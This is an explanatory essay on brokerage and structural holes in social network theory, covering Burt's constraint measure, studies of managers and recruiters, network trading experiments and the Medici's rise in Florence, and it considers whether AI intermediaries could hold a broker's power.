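# Brokerage, structural holes and the power of AI intermediaries

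## What is a structural hole, and what does a broker gain from one?

In the study of social networks, a broker is a person or organisation through which two others communicate or trade when they have no direct contact. The gap between those two is a structural hole. The American sociologist Ronald Burt, who coined the term, argued in *Structural Holes* (1992) that brokers get information early and have a stronger bargaining position. Researchers have since applied the idea to managers, investment bankers, drug traffickers and the Medici of Renaissance Florence. AI assistants and agents now handle dealings between people, firms and public agencies by writing, filtering, summarising, matching and bargaining. An AI system through which these dealings pass is an AI intermediary. Whether it gains a broker's power, and whether the system or the company behind it benefits, depends on what that power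 consists of among people.

### Three people and a gap

*Structural Holes*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Robert Hanneman and Mark Riddle, describes the smallest case, which has three people called A, B and C. Suppose that each has a tie to the other two, meaning a regular channel of communication or exchange. If A wants to trade, A is in a poor position to bargain, because B and C can always trade with each other instead. Now suppose B and C have no tie, perhaps because they have never heard of one another or because setting up a connection would cost too much. A still has two possible partners, while B and C have only A. A has no more money or skill than before, but is in a better bargaining position solely because B and C have no tie to each other.

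Two departments on the same corridor can have a structural hole between them. Burt points out in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* that people on either side of a hole may know the other group exists, but they are busy with their own affairs and pay it little attention, so different information circulates on each side. He compares the hole to an insulator in an electric circuit.

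In *Network Structure of Advantage*, Burt (2012) traces structural holes to ordinary conversation. People who work together get tired of repeating their explanations, so they make up shorthand. They then build new understandings on top of it, and after a while much of what they know makes little sense to outsiders. Because people on opposite sides of a hole usually have trouble understanding each other, a broker who only forwards messages between them may not be of much use.

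### Where the idea came from

The German sociologist Georg Simmel had most of the intuition by 1902. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, he argued that going from two people to three changes a relationship far more than going from three to four, because a third person can do things that neither member of a pair can. The third person can mediate between the other two. Simmel observed that when a neutral person repeats one side's claims to the other, the claims lose the angry tone that would have provoked an angry answer. The third person can also profit from the other two's rivalry, as what Simmel called the *tertius gaudens* ("the third who rejoices"), or stir up the rivalry on purpose.

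A broker needs little strength to do any of this. Simmel's example is a small parliamentary party that sits between two large ones of nearly equal size. Its few votes decide the outcome, so it can demand far more than its size would suggest. But the broker's advantage lasts only as long as the two sides stay divided. Simmel wrote that after the Norman conquest, the kings of England could put themselves between Norman and Anglo-Saxon law, which did not fit together, and that royal power declined as the two peoples merged. He also observed that mediators separate the people they unite, because they take the place of a direct connection that might have formed.

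Seventy years later, Granovetter (1973) expressed the intuition in terms of networks in *The Strength of Weak Ties*. He defined a tie's strength as some combination of its emotional intensity, the time two people spend on it, how much they confide in each other and the services they exchange. Suppose Anna has strong ties to both Ben and Carla. She spends a lot of time with each, so Ben and Carla will probably meet, and since close friends tend to be alike, they will probably get on. Triangles with two strong sides and the third side missing should therefore be rare. Granovetter cited some evidence for this from an analysis of 651 charts of who chooses whom. In 90% of the charts, triangles of roughly this kind appeared less often than they would by chance.

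Granovetter then supposed that the rare triangle never occurs, and asked which ties can be bridges. A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two points. If Anna has strong ties to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla also have a tie, so Anna can reach Ben through Carla and her tie to Ben is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is unusual in a network of any size. Apart from that case, all bridges are weak ties. A rumour that people tell only to their close friends therefore stays within the same few cliques, and it spreads further only when someone tells an acquaintance.

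Burt shifted the emphasis from the tie to the gap it spans. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020), a review of 170 studies, quotes his 1992 book: "Tie weakness is a correlate, not a cause". On this view, a strong tie across a hole works as well as a weak one, and in the example Burt has used for years, the most important ties are strong.

### Information and control

That example is an imaginary network in which Robert and James each have seven contacts, six through strong ties and one through a weak tie. James's contacts all belong to one group and deal constantly with each other. Robert's contacts come from three separate groups and have no ties among themselves. James is very well informed about his own group, but probably hears most things several times. He also has some protection, because people who all know each other can act together against anyone who cheats one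 of them. Robert hears about three groups, with less repetition.

This gives Robert an information advantage, which Burt divides into breadth, timing and the ability to translate. For example, a plumber might work for two firms that have no dealings with each other, one that builds houses and one that restores churches. On Monday she hears that the house-builder is about to let a crew of bricklayers go. On Tuesday the foreman at the church complains that he can't find bricklayers. For a day or two she knows something that neither firm knows and that would be worth money to both. She also knows that the foreman will want people who can work with lime mortar, and how to ask a crew that has only built new houses whether they can.

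A broker gains a control advantage by deciding what passes between the parties, and on what terms. Robert can bring his contacts together or keep them apart, which in Burt's account gives him an outsized say in whose interests the meeting serves. He can present himself differently to each contact because they don't talk to each other, and the information he passes on may be accurate, vague or distorted. *Betweenness Centrality*, another chapter of Hanneman and Riddle's textbook on LibreTexts, gives an everyday example. A professor who wants the university's chancellor to buy him a new computer must send the request through his department chair, then a dean, then an executive vice chancellor, and any of them can delay or stop it. If he also holds a post in the business school, he can send a second request through that school, which gives the people on the original route less power over him.

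Burt holds that information and control reinforce each other and build up together over time, but a broker can have one without the other. The plumber has an information advantage as long as she learns things before the two firms do, even if they could telephone each other at any time. The dean's advantage depends on there being no second channel. A clerk who can hold back a sealed envelope controls its contents without knowing what they are. Evidence that a party sees a great deal therefore doesn't show that it controls anything.

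### What brokers do with the position

*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) describes four levels of brokerage, from simplest to most demanding, by which a person can create value across a structural hole. The example of the plumber can illustrate all four.

The simplest form of brokerage is to make each side aware of the other's interests and difficulties. For example, a broker might tell a group of church restorers why a house-builder never has anyone to spare in spring. Burt thinks this is valuable because so much conflict inside organisations comes from people misunderstanding the constraints on their colleagues.

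He ranks the transfer of good practice above that. The restorers photograph every pipe before they close a wall. The plumber sees that the house-builder would save money by doing the same, and she explains it to him as a way to have fewer call-backs. She has to know both groups to recognise that the habit would be useful elsewhere and to explain it in terms the other group understands.

Drawing an analogy is harder, because the groups seem unrelated. The plumber might hear from a friend who is a theatre nurse that staff count the instruments before they close up a patient, and wonder about counting her tools before closing up a floor. Burt remarks that people who have spent a long time inside one group resist such analogies. They look for differences, which can always be found, so that they can say their own situation is a special case.

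At the level of synthesis, the broker combines elements from both groups into something neither had. The plumber might sell a maintenance service for old houses that combines the restorers' way of surveying an old building with the house-builder's way of scheduling work.

A reliable messenger could manage the lowest level of brokerage. The higher levels require understanding and leave more to the broker's judgement about what would be useful to whom. They also make it harder for the parties to tell what the broker has left out, although Burt's 2004 article is about where good ideas come from, not concealment.

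### Betweenness and the essential intermediary

To test any of this, researchers need to identify the brokers from a map of ties. Betweenness, which Linton Freeman proposed in 1977, measures how often a party lies on the shortest paths between others. For every pair of other parties, researchers find the shortest path or paths between them and calculate the share that runs through the party being measured. The betweenness score is the sum of these shares. Burt reads it as a count of the holes to which a person has monopoly access. Someone with two contacts who have no tie to each other has one connection to broker, while someone with four such contacts has six, one for each pair. In the imaginary network, almost half of all indirect connections run through Robert, whose betweenness score is 47.0, compared with 5.2 for James.

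A high score can still exaggerate a broker's power, because the calculation counts only shortest paths. LibreTexts notes that two people facing a reluctant broker are likely to use another route if there is one, even if it is longer and less efficient. An essential intermediary is a broker who lies on *every* path between two parties, so they cannot deal without that broker. Robert is essential between two of his three groups, because removing his tie to one particular contact would leave no path between them. He may not be essential for reaching the third group, because although he has only one direct tie to it, other people may have their own.

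Essential positions are probably uncommon. Granovetter doubted that a single tie is often the only path between two points in a large network, and introduced the "local bridge", a tie whose removal would force people to take a detour. The longer the detour, the more the tie matters. Brokers likewise matter more when the way around them is longer, and most are better thought of as difficult, rather than impossible, to bypass.

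### Constraint

The measure that Burt devised himself, and on which most of the empirical research rests, is constraint. It goes up as a person's contacts become fewer or more closely tied to one another, so that *low* constraint is supposed to indicate many structural holes. For a person *i* the formula is

$$c_i=\sum_{j}\Big(p_{ij}+\sum_{q\neq i,j}p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\Big)^2$$

where *j* runs over the person's contacts and *q* over the contacts other than *j*.

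The term $p_{ij}$ is the share of *i*'s network time and energy that goes to contact *j*. The documentation of igraph, a software library for network analysis, defines it as the sum of the tie strengths from *i* to *j* and from *j* to *i*, divided by the same sum totaled over all of *i*'s contacts.

The product $p_{iq}\,p_{qj}$ is the share of *i*'s effort that reaches *j* indirectly, through *q*. It multiplies the share of *i*'s effort that goes to *q* by the share of *q*'s effort that goes to *j*. If Anna gives Ben a quarter of her time and Ben gives Carla a quarter of his, a sixteenth of Anna's effort reaches Carla through Ben. The inner sum adds up these indirect shares, so the whole bracket is the proportion of *i*'s network that depends on *j*, directly or indirectly.

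Squaring gives extra weight to concentration. Someone who splits her effort equally between two contacts with no tie to each other scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she splits it nine to one, she scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

If a person has equally strong ties to four contacts who have no ties to one another, each contact gets a share of 0.25. There are no indirect routes to any contact, so each contributes 0.25² = 0.0625, for a total of 0.25.

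If the four contacts also have equally strong ties to one another, her own shares are still 0.25, but each contact now splits his effort equally among four ties, one to her and three to the others. Her effort can therefore reach any one contact by three indirect routes, which add 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to her direct share of 0.25. The bracket comes to 0.4375, its square is about 0.191, and the sum over the four contacts is about 0.77. Her constraint is about three times what it was, although she has the same number of contacts.

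In an intermediate case, one of the four contacts, the partner, has ties to the other three, who have none among themselves. The partner's bracket is then 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the total constraint is about 0.68, more than half of it due to him. The broker now has only three unconnected pairs to bring together instead of six, and the partner can also connect those without her.

Burt multiplies the scores by 100. Among 841 managers whose networks he compared in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, the average was 27.9, with a standard deviation of 10.5; Robert would score about 15 and James about 31. The formula misbehaves a little at the edges. Two contacts with a tie to each other give 1.125, which Burt rounds down to 1, and for a person with no contacts at all it is undefined. (Some software reports zero for such people, which would make hermits the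 greatest brokers of all. Burt assigns them the maximum.)

A more awkward property of constraint is that it can be lower for a person with no structural holes among her contacts than for a person with several. Twelve contacts who all know one another give a constraint of 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 for three contacts who are strangers to each other. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* argues that in practice the index mostly measures how many contacts a person has and how evenly she treats them.

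### What would have to be true of an AI system

The formulas don't require the party in the middle to be human, and the dots in Burt's diagrams can stand for people, companies or whole cities. But the theory applies to an AI system only if messages, offers or introductions pass through it on their way from one party to another. It doesn't apply to a program that helps one person with a crossword, however much information the program has.

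The parties must also lack good alternatives. If they can easily write to each other directly, or switch to another system that does the same job, the AI system is in the same position as the dean whose professor has a second appointment. It may still learn a lot from what passes through it, but it has little power over the parties.

Somebody must also be able to benefit from using the system's discretion. "Networks do not act", Burt writes, "they are a context for action". Research on brokerage has tended to overlook this. Of the 170 studies that Kwon and colleagues reviewed, 115 dealt only with the broker's position and 23 only with the broker's behaviour. A telephone line can be the only path between two callers and gain nothing, since it carries whatever they say, while the telephone company may gain a lot because it sets the charges. A human broker usually holds the position, exercises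 the discretion and keeps the profit. With an AI system, the discretion may lie in the model, in its developer's training or in the deploying operator's instructions, and the profit may go to another party.

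## Do brokers really do better than others?

In many studies, brokers are paid more, evaluated better and promoted faster than their colleagues. But *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* cites some studies in which people with low constraint earned more than others, some in which they earned less, and some that found no difference. Even if the findings were consistent, they wouldn't explain why brokers do well. Brokers might benefit from the information they hear or can withhold, or they might be the kind of people who would do well anywhere.

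### Pay, promotion and ideas in an electronics company

Burt looked for an information advantage among 673 managers who ran the supply chain of one of America's largest electronics companies in 2001. Some bought goods from outside vendors and others moved them within the company. Structural holes were common. Among the 89 most senior people, only 15 of 514 discussion ties ran directly between different business units. In a web questionnaire, managers named the people they most often discussed supply-chain issues with and said how often those people discussed them with one another. Burt calculated constraint from the 455 replies and compared it with the company's personnel records.

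Burt first adjusted salaries for rank, role, age, education, business unit and location, which together accounted for 78.6% of the variation. In the two lowest of the five ranks, constraint made no detectable difference to pay. Each additional point of constraint was associated with about $221 less in salary among senior managers, and about $688 less among directors and vice presidents. An executive who scored ten points lower than an otherwise similar colleague therefore earned nearly $7,000 more. Burt argues that people in higher ranks have more say in what their work involves, and depend more on spotting worthwhile projects and knowing who could carry them out. Junior managers may hear just as much but have little freedom to act on it.

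Evaluations and promotions did not differ by rank in this way. Across the company, 16% of managers received an "outstanding" rating two years in a row, but the predicted figure for a manager with a constraint of only 10 was 32%. In the year after the survey, 42% of managers won a promotion or an above-average raise. The predicted figure was 68% for a manager with a constraint of 10 and 28% for one at the maximum of 100.

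The questionnaire also asked each manager for the one change they would make to improve the supply chain. Two senior managers, who each ran one of the company's largest business units, rated the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing whose they were. Ideas from the third of managers with the lowest constraint averaged 2.4, and those from the third with the highest averaged 1.5. One highly rated proposal was to involve supply-chain staff before engineers wrote a familiar supplier into a bid. Both judges dismissed 14% of the ideas from the low-constraint group and 43% of those from the high-constraint group. One judge refused to rate ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny". Age, education and rank had no clear link with an idea's value once Burt took constraint into account.

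Some of this may be because the judges worried about coordination between business units and so preferred ideas from people with contacts in several. Burt doubts it, because executives' concerns were closest to the judges', yet their ideas did no better than those of lower-ranking managers with the same constraint. He accepts that only an experiment could settle the question.

The managers also did surprisingly little with their ideas. Those who discussed them mostly did so with colleagues at the center of their own circle, and Burt inferred that they wanted to show competence and entertain familiar colleagues more than to change how the company worked. The brokers seem to have benefited from hearing things in several groups, even though they rarely carried their own ideas from one group to another.

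### What the recruiters' email contained

Burt could see who talked to whom, but not what they said. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) analysed both, using ten months of email from an American executive recruiting firm with 14 offices, where 87% of eligible employees agreed to take part. Recruiters match job candidates with client companies, so they are brokers by profession.

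Aral and Van Alstyne thought that the usual account of brokerage overlooked how often people communicate. A contact in a distant group may know many things that you don't, but you probably hear from her less often than from a close colleague. They illustrate the problem with two imaginary people, Alex and Beth. Alex's two contacts are strangers to each other. Each knows of four job openings that the other doesn't, and tells Alex about two of them, so he hears of four. Beth's two contacts are close to each other and know of the same four openings, but each tells her about three. She learns of three from one friend, and each opening that the other friend mentions has a one-in-four chance of being new to her. She therefore hears of 3 + 3 × 1/4 = 3.75 openings on average, slightly fewer than Alex.

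Now suppose each contact knows of twelve openings. Alex still hears of four. Beth still hears of three from one friend, but each of the three the other friend mentions now has a nine-in-twelve chance of being new to her, so her total rises to 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 on average. She also does better when news changes quickly, because a friend who had nothing to add on Monday may have plenty to tell her on Thursday.

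To see which case the recruiters were in, Aral and Van Alstyne turned each email into a list of keyword counts. They measured how varied a person's incoming email was by how far each message lay from the average message in the inbox. They also estimated the total amount of new information by multiplying this variety by the number of messages. They then followed the same recruiters from month to month as their networks changed. (They measured the openness of a network by its lack of constraint.)

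When a recruiter's network became more open by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), messages per contact fell by about 21%. The messages the recruiter received were about 0.15 standard deviations more varied, as Burt's theory predicts. However, the total amount of new information depended much more on messages per contact than on openness. A one-standard-deviation rise in messages per contact went with 0.35 standard deviations more new information, while the same rise in openness went with only 0.07 more.

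Part of that difference is arithmetic, because the number of messages is one of the two quantities that make up the total. A recruiter who gets more messages from each contact will therefore tend to score higher. The fall in messages per contact doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to show that recruiters with wide networks had to accept thinner ties.

A one-standard-deviation increase in new information was associated with about $2,900 more revenue per recruiter per month and projects that finished 12 days sooner. The benefit shrank as the amount grew and turned negative beyond roughly the average amount, perhaps because recruiters had more news than they could use. Recruiters with open networks also finished projects sooner than their new information alone would predict, and Aral and Van Alstyne suggest that power or influence within the firm may explain the difference.

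They also suggest why Burt's managers did so well with wide networks. In his questionnaire, he asked for an idea of up to 2,000 characters, and simple ideas pass easily between people with weak ties. Complicated work, in which many pieces of knowledge depend on each other, needs longer conversations.

### What a trader on every path can charge

Researchers can rarely separate a control advantage from an information advantage in an office, because the same person usually has both. In a laboratory, they can give everyone the same information and decide who may deal with whom.

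Sociologists began to run such experiments in the 1970s. Karen Cook and Richard Emerson had students bargain over points through computer terminals, with each student able to deal only with certain others. In a 1983 experiment by Cook, Emerson and two colleagues, five people were linked in what was effectively a chain, and each could make only one deal per round. The person in the middle was the most central but had less power than the two people next to the ends. Those two did better because each had a partner at the end who had nobody else worth dealing with.

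The economists Choi, Galeotti and Goyal later tested the position of the essential intermediary directly in *Trading in Networks* (2014), an experiment with 156 students at University College London. In each round, a good worth 100 tokens had to travel from a source to a destination through one or more intermediaries, each of whom named a price from 0 to 100. A computer chose the path with the lowest total price, provided that the total was no more than 100. Intermediaries on that path received their prices, the source and the destination split the remainder equally, and the other intermediaries received nothing.

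Suppose that there are two paths with one intermediary on each. If one asks for 30 tokens, the other can ask for 29 and take the trade, and this undercutting should drive both prices towards zero. A sole intermediary on the only path has nobody to undercut her and can ask for all 100. In larger networks the theory allows several outcomes, including some in which everyone asks for too much and no trade takes place. That is why the experiment was needed. The intermediaries' combined share of the 100 tokens in the final 20 of the 60 rounds was as follows:

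| Arrangement | Intermediaries' share |
|---|---|
| One intermediary on the only path | 99% |
| Two intermediaries in a row on the only path | about 96% |
| Competing paths that share one or two essential intermediaries | 62–83% |
| Competing paths with no essential intermediary, in a network with hubs | about 28% |
| Ring of 6 or 10 people, with two separate paths | 10–20% |
| Ring of 4 people, with two separate paths | about 5% |

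In arrangements with both essential and ordinary intermediaries, the essential ones took between 67% and 80% of the intermediaries' combined share, although they never outnumbered the others. In one arrangement, the essential intermediary asked for about 50 tokens, the only other person on the shorter path asked for about 24, and the three on the longer path asked for about 8 each.

People usually keep far less than 99% in experiments where one person decides how to divide a sum with another. Choi and colleagues suggest that the students felt entitled to what their position could earn them. The source and destination were often computer-generated, which might have made greed easier, but the intermediaries behaved no differently when one of the two was a person.

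Intermediaries can also profit when none of them is essential. *Trading in Complex Networks* (Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2019) reports results from the same game played in networks of 26 people. If only essential intermediaries had power, the cheapest path should have cost almost nothing, but it cost 28 tokens on average in networks with randomly placed ties. In "small-world" networks, where most ties are local and a few are long-distance, it cost 77 on average, and almost a third of the trades failed because even the cheapest path cost more than 100.

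The players seem to have followed a rule of thumb, raising their price after a round in which they were on the chosen path and lowering it after one in which they were not. Their position in the network had no detectable effect on the prices they asked, but people with high betweenness earned more because they were on the cheapest path more often. Five or six people usually shared the proceeds of a trade, though, so none of them had nearly as much power as a sole intermediary. Large total charges can therefore come from a long chain of people who each add a little.

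All of these networks were fixed, so a buyer who disliked the price could not find another route. Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2023), in *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks*, studied networks that participants formed themselves, in groups of 10, 50 and 100. When only people on every path between two traders could earn from brokerage, the stable networks consisted of interconnected loops, and differences in earnings remained modest. A loop gives traders a second path, so no intermediary on it is on every path.

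Laboratory experiments also don't let brokers choose whom to charge, as many real brokers can. Isabel Fernandez-Mateo's *Who Pays the Price of Brokerage?* (2007) examined this choice at a staffing agency. Long-standing clients paid lower prices, and the agency made up for their discount by paying workers less. A broker that has to give way to one side can thus protect its margin at the expense of the other. Someone who looked only at what clients paid might conclude that the agency had little power.

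### What the constraint score measures

The studies of managers and recruiters both rely on constraint, and *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* argues that the index hardly measures structural holes at all. Recall that each contact's contribution to the score is the square of a direct share plus an indirect share. If $s_{ij}$ stands for the indirect share, multiplying out the square gives

$$c_i=\sum_j p_{ij}^2+2\sum_j p_{ij}s_{ij}+\sum_j s_{ij}^2$$

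The first sum is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it depends only on how many contacts a person has and how evenly she divides her time among them, not on whether those contacts know each other. Any information about structural holes therefore has to come from the other two sums.

Those sums can be large. For the person with four contacts who all know one another, the first sum is 0.25 and the other two bring the total to about 0.77. If everyone in a company had four equally close contacts, differences in constraint would reflect who knew whom. But people have anywhere from one contact to dozens, and all three sums tend to shrink as the number of contacts rises. Differences in that number can then outweigh everything else.

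To find out how often this happens, *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* simulated 84,080 networks of 5 to 400 members, built to resemble real social networks. It calculated how much each part of the formula contributed to the differences in constraint between members. In networks of more than 100 members where all ties were equally strong, the number of contacts accounted for about 110% of the variation, which is possible because other parts of the formula partly cancel it out. In networks with fewer than about 70 members, ties among contacts did contribute, but an opposite effect offset them. Even in the two imaginary networks that Burt uses to explain his theory, the number and evenness of contacts accounted for more than 100% of the variation.

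They then repeated two earlier studies with real data. The first was Burt's study of American manufacturing, in which industries with low constraint had higher profit margins. Constraint had a correlation of 0.94 with the Herfindahl index, and the part of constraint that reflects ties among contacts had no significant link with profits. The second study covered investment banks from 1979 to 2001, and the correlation was 0.99. After the researchers separated out the Herfindahl index, the rest of constraint was associated with a larger market share, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

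This is a serious problem for the evidence, because "people with several contacts do better than people with one or two" is a much older and less interesting claim than Burt's. The problem does not refute his theory, and *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* takes no position on whether the theory is true. But a study that meant to measure brokerage and instead measured the number of contacts leaves the effects of brokerage unknown.

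The objection probably applies to the electronics company, although the managers there were not part of the new analysis. Directors and vice presidents had 12.6 discussion partners on average, compared with 3.4 for managers in the lowest rank. The number of colleagues who named a manager correlated at −0.77 with constraint. In Burt's favour, that count did not significantly improve his prediction of salary once he had included rank and constraint. But it is not the same as a manager's total number of contacts, so this is only a partial check.

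The recruiters' email provides better evidence. Aral and Van Alstyne held the number of contacts constant, one of the controls that *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* recommends, and open networks were still associated with more varied information. They did not separately control for how evenly recruiters divided their messages among contacts, and their revenue comparisons list no control for the number of contacts. The claim that brokers hear more varied news is therefore better supported than the claim that structural holes make them richer.

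### Do able people become brokers?

A better index would not solve the problem of selection. A clever and sociable manager may make friends in several departments and also win promotion, without the friendships causing the promotion. Promotion may also create the contacts, since it brings invitations to meetings with people from other groups.

As a measure of ability, Burt had 114 managers' grades from a company leadership course. Managers with open networks had earned better grades, as one would expect if able people become brokers. However, grades did not predict the value of a manager's idea once he controlled for constraint, while constraint still did. He also recorded promotions in the year after the survey, which makes it less likely that the promotions created the networks. But colleagues may already seek out someone they expect to rise, and a course grade captures only part of what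 makes a good manager.

Aral and Van Alstyne compared each recruiter with herself in other months, which ruled out explanations based on fixed traits such as intelligence or charm. Some factors that change over time could still explain the results. For example, a big assignment may lead a recruiter both to write to more people and to bring in more revenue.

The best remedy would be to assign ties at random, and LinkedIn has come close by randomly varying how it recommended new contacts to more than 20 million users. In *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (2022), Karthik Rajkumar, Aral and three colleagues analysed these experiments and found that new ties to people with a moderate number of shared contacts led to more job moves than ties to people with very few or very many. This is good evidence that ties outside one's own circle can themselves help people, and that the most distant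 tie is not always the best. But the study concerns people who use a tie to find work, so it does not show what someone gains by being the link between two others.

The trading experiments largely remove the problem for the control advantage. In the London experiment, a computer randomly reassigned the students to positions in every round, so the essential intermediaries were no shrewder on average than anyone else. They still took nearly everything when the others could not trade without them.

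### What carries over to AI systems

The trading result is the safest to apply to an AI intermediary, because it came from the intermediaries' position and the rules of the game. If every deal between two parties had to pass through one AI system, whoever set its charges could ask for most of what the deal was worth. But adding a single rival path in the smallest network cut the intermediaries' share from 99% to about 5%, and two companies whose AI agents negotiate for them can usually still talk to each other directly.

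The recruiters' trade-off between wide and busy ties may not apply to AI assistants in the same way. A recruiter who writes to more groups has less time for each, while an AI assistant can hold long conversations with thousands of people at once. In principle, it could have both Alex's wide reach and Beth's talkative contacts. But it would gain an information advantage only if it, or the company that runs it, could use what it learned in one conversation in another.

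The findings on salary and promotion are harder to transfer to AI systems. They describe an employer rewarding people who were free to act on what they knew, and junior managers, who had less freedom, saw no gain in pay. An AI system that only passes on messages under narrow instructions may be more like the junior managers than the vice presidents.

Constraint itself is not useful for judging an AI system's power. A system with equal ties to a million users who are all strangers to one another would have a constraint of one in a million. If they all knew one another and could deal directly, its constraint would still be only about four in a million.

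## How did the Medici turn a place between rival families into rule over Florence?

Cosimo de' Medici, a banker in fifteenth-century Florence, gained control of a state, which is far more power than higher pay or a bigger cut of a trade. The families who ran the city exiled him in 1433, but a year later he returned in triumph and they went into exile instead. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, argued that the Medici won because they alone connected groups of supporters who had little to do with each other or with the rest of the elite.

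### The families and the records

Florence was a republic. Every two months, officials drew names from bags to choose the council of priors that governed it. Padgett and Ansell call a family "patrician" if one of its members had sat on the council before 1343, and "new men" if its first member joined later. The Medici's opponents, whom they call the oligarchs, had controlled the city since 1382.

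Padgett and Ansell coded nine kinds of relation among 92 elite families, mostly from Dale Kent's history *The Rise of the Medici* (1978). These were marriage, four economic relations (trade, partnership, bank employment and property), patronage, personal loans, friendship and surety (putting up money to guarantee an exile's good behaviour). A "family" meant everyone with the same surname, typically about nine households. The marriages date from 1394 to 1434, and fathers arranged them partly as political alliances.

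Families on the Medici side were about as wealthy as the oligarchs. In the tax records, their median wealth was 20,874 florins, compared with 21,053 for the oligarchs. Patricians were a majority on both sides, making up 26 of the 42 Medici families and 34 of the 41 oligarch ones. These figures don't support the view, held by people at the time, that the conflict was between old money and rising new men.

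Families' ties predicted their loyalty much better. Padgett and Ansell grouped families by whom they married and did business with, and found a cluster of families that could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici. In that cluster, 93% actively supported the Medici. This figure may slightly overstate how well ties predicted loyalty, because Kent identified Medici supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, and families with ties to the Medici were more likely to have corresponded with them.

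### A party with one centre

Within their own party, the Medici married one set of families and did business with another. Their in-laws were mostly patricians from other parts of the city, such as the Guicciardini, who lived across the river. Their business partners and borrowers were mostly new men from their own quarter, San Giovanni. Only 14% of Medici marriages were within the quarter, compared with 36% for four of the leading oligarch families. But 59% of the Medici's economic ties were within the quarter, compared with 31% for the same four families. The Tornabuoni were the only supporters who had both marriage and economic ties to the Medici. The Medici also had both kinds of tie with some families outside the party, such as the Bardi and the Guasconi, whose active members mostly sided with the oligarchs.

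These followers had few ties of their own. The typical family that married into the Medici had married into only two others, while the in-laws of the four leading oligarch families had married into four or five. A Medici supporter therefore needed the Medici to reach anyone important, including other Medici supporters. Any who were unhappy with Cosimo had no safe way to find each other and plan a revolt.

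Marriage records cast doubt on Padgett and Ansell's view that the two halves of the party stayed apart partly because patricians would not lower themselves to marry new men. *Marriage and elite structure in Renaissance Florence, 1282-1500* (Padgett, 2011) found, from records of about 10,500 marriages, that old families eligible for office married new men about as often as chance would predict, though old noble families whom the law barred from office did avoid them. In Padgett and Ansell's 1993 article, 30 of the 161 marriages joined a patrician to a new man, which is also about as many as random matching would have produced. Living in different neighbourhoods may have done more to keep the Medici's followers apart.

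### How central were the Medici?

Most students of networks learn about the Medici from a much smaller data set. It covers 16 families that R. Breiger and P. Pattison selected from Padgett's data, with 20 marriage ties and 15 business ties, according to Netzschleuder's *Padgett Florentine families* (2020). In the marriage network, the Medici have a betweenness of 47.5, according to *a foray into network analysis* (2018). The Guadagni come next with 23.2, then the Albizzi with 19.3, and the Strozzi have 9.3. *4.3 Betweenness Centrality*, a chapter of an online textbook on Bookdown, attributes the Medici's rise to their high betweenness.

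The ranking depends on which families one includes. In a marriage network of 96 families, which the online tutorial *Centrality* analyses, the Strozzi come first with 1,370, ahead of the Medici with 1,030. The Strozzi were on the losing side. Starnini, in *Centrality*, a lecture on the same marriages, also looked at loans between 72 families, and there the Medici were far ahead. The scores are easier to compare as shares of all the shortest connections between other families:

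| Family | Marriages, 16 families | Marriages, 96 families | Loans, 72 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medici | 52% | 26% | 53% |
| Guadagni | 25% | 7% | – |
| Albizzi | 21% | 22% | – |
| Strozzi | 10% | 35% | 3% |

Even in the small network, the Medici's prominence may reflect little more than their number of marriages. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) generated 1,000 random networks in which each of the 16 families kept its number of marriages but not its partners. The Medici were about as close to the other families in these networks as in the real one, though the test measured only how few steps separated them from other families, not how often they stood between other families. The same difficulty affects constraint.

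Padgett and Ansell's argument depends less on either score than on whether followers had a route around the Medici. *Middlemen and Contestation in Directed Networks* (2016) examined this in a version of the network with 32 families. Only 3 of the 31 marriages linked the two parties, and removing the Medici cut the parties off from each other. On an index of how many pairs depended entirely on one family for their connection, the Medici scored 0.470 and the next-highest families 0.213. The Pazzi and the Albizzi overtake the Medici if a marriage counts only in the direction the bride travelled, but news presumably travelled both ways.

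On paper, three new marriages in the right places would have undone the Medici's position by giving everyone in that network a way around them. The oligarchs tried something like this in 1434, when the Peruzzi arranged a marriage with the Guicciardini, apparently to win them over. The Guicciardini ended up divided.

### The oligarchs fail to turn up

The oligarchs had many ties among themselves, but these did not help them act together. On 26 September 1434 their leader, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, told his supporters to bring their troops to a piazza so that they could seize the government. (Padgett and Ansell's article gives the year as 1433, evidently a misprint, since Slovaronline's *ALBIZZI FAMILY* places the attempt in 1434, a year after Cosimo's exile.) Only some came, and they looked around to see who else was there. While Rinaldo sent for more men, especially from Palla Strozzi, others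 changed their minds and drifted away.

In Machiavelli's history of Florence, which IntraText publishes online, Rinaldo had earlier proposed taking up arms before a new council could take office, and Palla Strozzi was among those who disliked the plan.

The Medici's supporters went straight to the palace to join the priors, although Cosimo and his brother were still in Venice. Rinaldo's men saw that they had no chance, so there was no battle. In Padgett and Ansell's explanation, each oligarch had many equals to consult and several possible leaders to follow, whereas the Medici's supporters all took their lead from one family. But the Medici's supporters also had an easier task, because they were defending a lawful government that had already prepared for an attack, while Rinaldo's men were trying to start a coup.

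### A party that nobody planned

In Padgett and Ansell's account, the oligarchs built this network for Cosimo by accident. In 1378 Florence's wool workers revolted, and some patricians, including several Medici, took their side. When the old families regained power in 1382, they refused to marry the patricians they saw as traitors and increasingly married each other across neighbourhoods. The Medici could keep their rank only by marrying other outcasts, who mostly lived elsewhere in the city.

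The family avoided complete ruin, perhaps because in 1393 its head calmed a crowd that wanted him to lead another revolt. By the early 1420s the oligarchs had relented enough to marry a few Medici, which gave the family ties to both sides.

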